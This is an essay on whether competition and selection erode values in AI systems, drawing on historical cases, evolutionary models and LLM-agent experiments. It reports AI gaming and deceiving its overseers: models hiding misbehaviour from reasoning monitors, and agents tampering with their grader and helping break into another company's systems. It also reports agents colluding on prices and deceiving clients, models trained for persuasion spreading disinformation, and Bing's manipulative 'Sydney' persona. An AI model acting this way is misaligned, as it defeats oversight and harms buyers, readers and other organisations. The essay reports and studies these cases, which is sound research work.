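Boudry and Friederich answer with two historical cases. Airlines competed fiercely, but flying became much safer because passengers cared about safety and governments regulated it. After the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 exposed failures in Pan Am's security, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy, measured by deaths per unit of energy, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its safety standards.

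These cases refute the idea that competition always makes a dangerous technology more dangerous. But two successes do not show how often technologies become safer, and it matters who suffers the harm. Airline passengers can choose another airline. Cars also became safer for their buyers, but, as Dafoe notes, the combustion engine contributed to climate change, which mostly harms people who had no part in the sale. Nuclear power is the better precedent for AI, because an accident can harm people who never bought the electricity. Nuclear safety depended heavily on regulation, and regulators were guarding against well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant.

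Boudry and Friederich accept that AI will be harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and even its developers do not fully understand how it works. They reply that breeders succeeded for thousands of years without understanding genetics, although some of their experiments produced poisonous potatoes.

However, as Darwin noted, breeders can select only for traits they can observe. An advanced AI, unlike a dog, might study the selection criteria and pretend to meet them. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so deception cannot explain how selfishness first evolved.

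*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment that makes that reply less convincing. Researchers penalized AI models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Hiding it earned a better score, so no desire to survive was needed. The experiment involved training, not competition between generations of AI, but it shows how people who select for good behaviour can get only the appearance of it.

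Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further than Boudry and Friederich. Living things have to maintain themselves or die, so natural selection gave them a drive to survive. Language models such as ChatGPT produce answers for people and get their goals from users' instructions. Heylighen concludes that they have no motive to compete for resources or dominate anyone.

Even if that is right, an AI without such motives can still do harm in pursuit of a task. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The test shows that the lack of a survival instinct is not enough to keep people safe, though it does not show that selection had made the agents selfish.

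Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money. But they expect very intelligent AIs to plan their own evolution rather than leave it to chance. Planning doesn't remove the pressure to compete, however. Bostrom points out that groups that expect to lose may give up what they value before a rival forces them to.

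### When selection would favour helpful AI

Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to ask when competition would favour AI that benefits people. An "aligned" AI in their model uses some of its resources to help humans, and a "self-directed" one uses everything to make more copies of itself. If the aligned AI makes humanity richer and people then support all AI more generously, its rivals gain as much as it does without using any resources to help, which is the free-rider problem again. For an aligned AI to succeed, people have to support the AIs that help them more than the ones that don't.

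In the model, the reward is being restored after a failure. AIs of the same lineage share software and infrastructure, so one fault can disable many of them at once, and humans decide which to restore. The table shows a simple example with one normal round and one round with a failure. In the normal round, each self-directed AI becomes four, while each aligned AI only replaces itself. After the failure, humans restore all the aligned AIs and a tenth of the self-directed ones or, if they cannot tell the two kinds apart, 55% of both. Each figure is the factor by which a lineage's size changes.

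| Share of the lineage that is aligned | Normal round | Failure, humans favour aligned AI | Both rounds | Failure, humans cannot tell | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 2.2 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 0.64 | 1.41 | 0.55 | 1.21 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

When humans can recognize aligned AI, the mixed lineage does best and the entirely self-directed one shrinks, but the self-directed lineage wins easily when they can't. Lo and Zhao compare the accuracy of human rewards to relatedness in Hamilton's rule, since both determine how much of the benefit of helping goes to those who help.

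Accurate rewards are not enough to protect people either, because that protection can weaken as the human and AI populations change. If AI systems become good enough at restoring themselves, selection favours systems with no alignment at all, even when people judge perfectly. The AI population may also grow so large that human help is spread too thinly to matter. And judging AI takes effort while everyone benefits from the result, so people are tempted to leave it to others.

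Strict control may not solve the problem. Penalties have to be strong enough to discourage self-directed behaviour, but very strong ones can make evasion or pretence more attractive than compliance. If people impose alignment and then lift the restrictions, alignment gradually disappears unless they continue to reward it.

A more precise version of the domestication reply is that people can breed helpful AI as long as they can recognize it and it depends on them. But Lo and Zhao assume that helping people always slows an AI's growth. An AI that earns money by being useful may grow faster, and selection would then favour usefulness without any special reward. Cases in which an AI's customers gain but other people lose are harder.

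### Competing hard and keeping one's goals

Another reply is that competition need not affect values. An agent that cares about the distant future has the same reason as a ruthless one to gather resources now, whatever it plans to do with them later. If both follow the same winning strategy, neither set of values has an advantage.

Suppose two civilizations are settling the galaxies around them. One wants only to expand, and the other wants to fill the universe with happy lives. The second can also expand as fast as possible and create happy lives once there is nowhere left to go. Its probes must carry extra instructions, but these take up very little space compared with the engines, fuel and scientific knowledge. If the extra load slows them by one part in a trillion, they fall only a hundredth of a light year behind over ten billion light years. The expansion of the universe limits how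 many galaxies anyone can reach, so the gap can't keep growing until it matters.

If this is right, Bostrom's lovers of music and leisure would not have to lose. They could reinvest everything, grow at 10% like their rivals, and enjoy the proceeds later. But this would take great patience, and they would have to be able to defend what they had won. If competition never ended, they might never get to enjoy the proceeds.

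The strategy also works only for values that an agent can act on later. A company that wants to fund hospitals in a hundred years can be ruthless until then, but it can't put off treating its current workers fairly. The values in Dafoe's examples, such as privacy and equality, are mostly about how people live now, so an agent that suspends them to win gives them up for as long as the competition lasts.

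AI systems may also design more capable successors, which design successors of their own. An agent that wants its values to last has to check that each new design shares them, while one that doesn't mind can adopt the best design at once. If checking reduces a lineage's growth by 10% in each generation, a rival that starts at the same size but doesn't check will be about 190 times as large after 50 generations. Selection would then favour agents that care little about their successors' values.

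Supporters of the first reply say that computers can copy information almost perfectly by comparing several copies and correcting errors. Accurate copying prevents accidental changes, but it doesn't help an agent that needs a better design. Bostrom notes that agents may also change through learning, new abilities or recombination with parts of other minds.

The size of the advantage depends on how much effort checking takes. If AI systems learn to verify one another's goals easily, an agent that skips the checks gains little. A careless agent is also more likely to produce successors with different goals, which leaves it with fewer descendants that share its values. Selection might therefore favour moderate care over either extreme. Nobody knows how hard it will be to check the values of very advanced AI, so this dispute is still open.

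### What history would have to show

History bears differently on the claims that competition can erode values, that it usually does and that it inevitably will.

| Claim | What would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition can erode values | One clear case in which a value became rarer because those who held it lost | Evidence that such losses always had other causes |
| Competition usually erodes values that are costly to hold | A broad sample of conflicts between values and performance in which the values mostly lost | A similar sample in which they mostly survived |
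| Competition inevitably erodes such values | No exceptions under any conditions, and a reason to expect the same of AI | One costly value that lasted through long and intense competition |

The first claim is easy to accept in theory, since the Price equation allows cooperators to lose. The best historical examples concern institutions. The nobles' veto weakened Poland against its rivals, and shared command did the same to the Swabian League. Equally good examples concerning people's own values are harder to find, because researchers have rarely followed both the winners and the losers.

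Hendrycks's argument depends on something like the second claim, since he says that selfish AI is likely and suggests ways to prevent it. The examples of aviation and nuclear power cannot settle this claim, nor can a list of technologies that went badly. A fair test would choose cases before looking at how they turned out.

The third claim is harder to refute than it looks, because many apparent exceptions do not count. If war spread trust because trusting armies won, or trade spread fairness because fair dealers found more partners, then those values helped people to compete. Such cases show that competition can favour good values, but not what happens when a value stops being useful, as Bostrom fears could happen to love and play. A real exception would be a value that put its holders at a disadvantage for centuries and survived anyway. Even that would refute the claim only for humans,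 who reproduce slowly and cannot rewrite their own minds.

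## Whether the conditions that favoured cooperation hold for AI

Competition has rewarded cooperation mainly where groups needed many willing people, where losing groups disappeared or copied the winners, and where people could see and punish free-riders. Change was also usually slow enough for people to adapt their customs and laws. Advanced AI strengthens some of these conditions and weakens others.

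| Condition | Past competition | Competition with advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups need many willing people | Armies, tax offices and workplaces ran on human labour | AI may do most of the work |
| Losers disappear or copy winners | Clans scattered and firms closed, but imitators usually copied only some customs | Developers can copy a successful system completely |
| Others can see and punish free-riding | Neighbours and trading partners often knew who had cheated | It depends on what records and checks people build |
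| Change is slow | Useful customs took decades or centuries to spread | New systems can spread in days or weeks |

AI systems might cooperate very well under the new conditions. The greater doubt is whether people would share in the benefits.

### Dependence on workers, taxpayers and soldiers

States and companies serve people partly because they cannot function without them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could end this dependence, and that people could then lose control of society without any AI system seizing power. In outline, the argument is:

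1. People steer the economy, the state and culture deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying to, because all three run on human work and thought.
2. AI replaces people in one role after another. Companies and governments that keep people in these roles fall behind those that don't.
3. People then lose both kinds of influence. Strikes have little effect if AI can do the work, and people without wages have little to spend.
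4. The loss spreads from one area to another. Companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to lobby against limits on it, for example.
5. In the end, people may be unable to protect their interests, or even to afford land and energy that AI systems can use more profitably.

Workers in the United States have received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Wages therefore give ordinary people much of their say over what companies produce. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be different because it could also do the work people would move to.

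Governments also need people to pay taxes, run offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues, citing Tilly, argue that this dependence on citizens pushed states to become more inclusive. Soldiers and police can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, which limits even dictators, but AI weapons and surveillance could remove this limit.

History supports the claim that a state's dependence on people helps them only if they can refuse to cooperate. Mass armies often gave people bargaining power, but Prussia depended heavily on its peasants and never asked for their consent. If AI could replace almost anyone, far more people would be in the same position as those who cannot refuse.

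Kulveit and colleagues' closest example of a government that depends less on its citizens is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue. Its government has less need to consult taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. However, Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can evidently survive when a government depends less on its citizens' taxes. But oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so they do not show what happens when a government can do without those too.

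Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that cultural group selection limited how harmful customs could become, because communities with very harmful customs tended to fail in competition with others. If AI systems create and spread ideas themselves, an idea could spread widely even while the people around it suffer. But this protection was probably never strong. In New Guinea, even a custom that fully protected clans from extinction would have needed centuries to spread, and human sacrifice persisted in many Austronesian societies.

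In reply to the objection that people would notice they were losing power and stop it, Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedies can make people more dependent. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. Many people might not resist the relative form until they had little power left.

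*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, points out that gradual scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. This assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment could bring governments to power that restrict AI, or cause unrest that disrupts the building of data centres. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to resist such restrictions and AI-equipped police to suppress unrest. Their reply is more convincing for the later stages than the early ones, when workers, voters and soldiers still have the power to refuse. Much therefore depends on whether people act before AI replaces them in the jobs that give them that power.

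### Cooperation that leaves people out

The Price equation suggests that AI systems could be unusually good at cooperating with one another. Cooperation spreads when F, the share of variation that lies between groups, is greater than the ratio of what cooperators lose to what their group gains. Among the Kenyan herders, F for culture was at most 0.215. If each of several companies runs thousands of copies of one model with the same instructions, each company's copies hardly differ, so nearly all the variation lies between companies and F is close to 1. Competition between companies would then strongly favour models whose copies work well together.

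This calculation does not require the group to include people. Hendrycks expects AI-only groups to do better than groups that include humans. If he is right, the same selection would favour excluding people.

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested whether rivalry between teams makes AI agents more cooperative. Six agents built on the same language model played a repeated game in pairs. Each earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that agent got nothing and the other got 5. In the first version, there were no teams. In the second, two teams of three competed, and agents played only members of the other team. In the third, the teams still competed, but agents played their teammates too.

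| Model | No teams | Rival team only | Teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

The figures show how often agents cooperated. Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most in the last version, mainly because they cooperated with their own teammates. This looks like parochial cooperation, but the agents may just have been following the researchers' instruction to seek a high team score. Two teammates earn their team 6 points if both cooperate and only 2 if neither does.

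The first rounds are more informative, because the agents did not yet know who their opponent was. Qwen3 cooperated in 39% of first rounds in the last version and in 26–27% in the others. For Phi4, the figures were 43% and 29%. These are small models and each version ran only five times, so the differences are uncertain. The experiment also had no selection, since losing agents stayed in it.

Cooperation between AI systems can directly harm people. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) warns that agents working for different firms could collude to raise prices. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment by Yingtao Tian in which AI agents did coordinate prices, using advice another AI model had written for them. The agents cooperated at the expense of someone outside the deal, as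 the buyer and seller did in the mouse experiment.

### What spreads when developers copy winners

Selection can act much more efficiently on AI than on societies, because a developer can copy an entire AI system, whereas a people that admired a powerful neighbour could copy its prayers without its tax system. Which traits selection favours depends on what buyers reward.

Pilgrim and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated markets of 20 AI agents, which all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem and earned 100 units. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other ignored mistakes but charged 1 unit for every token (a small piece of text) an agent produced. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, which received a reworded version of the instructions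 used by one of the five most profitable agents.

To break even, an agent had to get at least 80% of its answers right in the first market, which punished mistakes, and use no more than 100 tokens in the second, which charged for them. The typical agent began far from either target and would have gone bankrupt in about five rounds. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the first market. In the second, where successful instructions included "Silence is mandatory", it fell from 37% to 10% because agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully.

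The agents did not know the rules or their own results, so none of them planned this. When Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random in another version, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewording alone may have improved the instructions. Selection still explains why the two markets ended so far apart.

The result supports the domestication reply, that people can breed the AI they want, but only for qualities that buyers check. Accuracy collapsed in the second market because nobody paid for it. Real customers would usually notice a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten, but they cannot check everything an AI tells them.

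El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied this problem in sales, elections and social media, using two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated readers, played by another AI model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the messages that most readers preferred. In one version, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

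The trained models won more often than their untrained versions when the two competed. The trained Llama won 56% of sales contests and 55% of election contests, and the trained Qwen won 58% of social media contests. People also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons. But the trained models also misled readers more often, although they were instructed to be truthful. The table shows how often another AI model found each problem before and after training that included readers' comments.

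| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about products | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

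El and Zou's most striking figure is the 189% rise in Qwen's disinformation, from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama also won more readers, but its disinformation on social media fell, so a model does not have to lie more to compete.

Competition does not seem to explain all of the increases. In sales, Qwen made more false claims after training but won only about half of its contests, so the claims did not help it much. Some of the change may be a side effect of the extra training. Comparing these models with models trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much.

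In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), AI agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder knew its real abilities, but the client knew only what the bidders said. After one session, agents reviewed it and rewrote their strategies. When the rules allowed deception, the Qwen agent's success rate rose from 12% to 56%, and it made more false claims.

The bidders were already making false claims in at least 80% of sessions before they had revised anything, even when nobody had given them permission to deceive. The experiment therefore shows agents learning to deceive more effectively, but is weaker evidence that competition makes honest agents dishonest. It also tested a single revision rather than evolution over many generations. A single design can easily give a misleading answer to the general question, as the comparison of 45 experiments on competition and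 morality showed.

### Whether anyone can see and punish free-riders

AI agents can sustain cooperation without rivalry between groups if they know how others have behaved. Vallinder and Hughes tested this in 2024 with groups of 12 agents, where each agent started with 10 units of a resource. In every round, half the agents decided how much to give to a partner, who received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so they couldn't return favours directly. But donors could see how much their partner had given in the previous round, how that partner's partner had behaved before that, and so on, up to three steps back.

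After 12 rounds, the richest half survived and passed their strategies to new agents. The researchers repeated this for ten generations and ran the whole experiment five times with each of three language models, all now long out of date.

Cooperation grew in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In those runs, the first generation gave away an average of 50% to 54% of its resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two, so a small initial difference may have decided the outcome. GPT-4o agents became less generous in all five runs, and several Gemini 1.5 Flash groups began to cooperate and then stopped.

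When Vallinder and Hughes showed donors only the recipient's previous move, cooperation among the Claude agents increased less. Letting agents spend their own resources to destroy a partner's helped the Claude groups, which almost never did so. Gemini agents punished partners this way in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer, so punishment apparently works only if agents use it sparingly.

Selection may not explain all of the growth in generosity. New Claude agents often gave more than the survivors whose strategies they had read, so in terms of the Price equation, part of the change may come from imperfect copying. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this, and Pilgrim and colleagues included random replacement in their experiment to address the same problem.

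Cooperation is harder to sustain in large anonymous groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 people who each used one of three AI models and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. The AI agents played in groups of 4 or 64, and could see how many others had cooperated but not who. The simulated people then tended to copy the choices of those who had earned more. The table shows the results after about 2,000 generations. Total earnings are scaled from 0% (the worst possible result) to 100% (the best).

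| Game | Public-spirited, groups of 4 | Public-spirited, groups of 64 | Earnings, groups of 4 | Earnings, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common fund | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think selection between groups probably helped cooperators in the small groups. When only four agents meet, some groups consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and these groups earn a lot.

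For the common fund, the rule F > c/b suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Paying in costs 1 and produces 2 for the group, so F would have to be above 1/2. If groups form at random, F is about 1 divided by group size, or 1/4 for groups of four and 1/64 for groups of 64. Both are too low for selection to favour agents that always pay in. But many of the public-spirited agents paid in only if enough others had done so in the last round. The threat that they will stop paying in probably works better in a group of four, where one agent's choice matters more to the others.

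People could give AI agents lasting identities and public records, which would make their behaviour easier to trace than that of a stranger in a city. Willis and colleagues recommend such reputation systems where many agents interact. The records would help agents punish one another for cheating, but they would protect people only if agents also lost business or access for harming those outside the deal.

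### How fast the change happens

In the simulated markets, accuracy rose or collapsed within 25 rounds, and a company could run that many rounds in a day. Human norms and institutions adapt much more slowly. The fishers of Alanya needed about ten years to work out their fishing rights, and trust took three years to start rising after American states opened their banking markets.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that societies needed decades to learn about spam, online radicalization and addictive social media. AI could produce new versions of these problems before people have learned to deal with the old ones. It could also test huge numbers of messages to find those that best exploit human weaknesses.

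A trait can also spread between AI systems without anyone choosing it. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and behaved in a moody, manipulative way. Users shared these conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that other companies' models could start behaving similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and developers now usually adjust their models to prevent such behaviour.

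Speed can also help people, because a company that discovers a fault in its system can correct or withdraw every copy at once, which no ruler could do with a bad custom. But the company has to notice the fault and accept the delay and expense of fixing it while its rivals carry on.

### Restraint among developers in 2026

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced that it had voluntarily delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and was not responding to any particular incident. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects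 such as alignment. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

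Anthropic's delay may slow the world's progress in AI by less than six weeks, because other companies can keep working while it waits. The decision resembles cooperation as researchers in social evolution use the term, because Anthropic bears most of the burden while everyone, including its rivals, shares whatever safety the delay provides. The other companies therefore have a reason to let Anthropic wait without waiting themselves.

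The announcement is evidence against the strongest view of competitive pressure, that no leading developer can slow down at all and stay competitive. It is weak evidence that developers can keep slowing down and stay competitive. A company with a lead can sometimes give up part of it for safety, as a rich city could spend money on things other than soldiers. The delay may also hurt Anthropic's competitive position less than it seems to, if a reputation for safety attracts customers and staff or better security prevents an expensive theft. In that case, caution would be a competitive advantage, and the decision would not show that a value can survive when it puts a company at a disadvantage.

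Amodei does not seem to think that one company's restraint is enough. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that an earlier essay, in September, had called for a slowdown in AI development. Gangwar reports that Anthropic wants other companies to delay as well. If they all delayed, each would lose less ground to the others, much as fishing rights let the fishers of Alanya protect their stocks without losing out to one another. Like the fishers, the companies would need a way to check that everyone was keeping to the agreement.

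To learn whether restraint is a competitive disadvantage, researchers would have to follow the companies for several years. They would need to record which ones delayed models for safety, whether those companies then lost customers, staff or investment, and whether such losses led them to shorten later delays.
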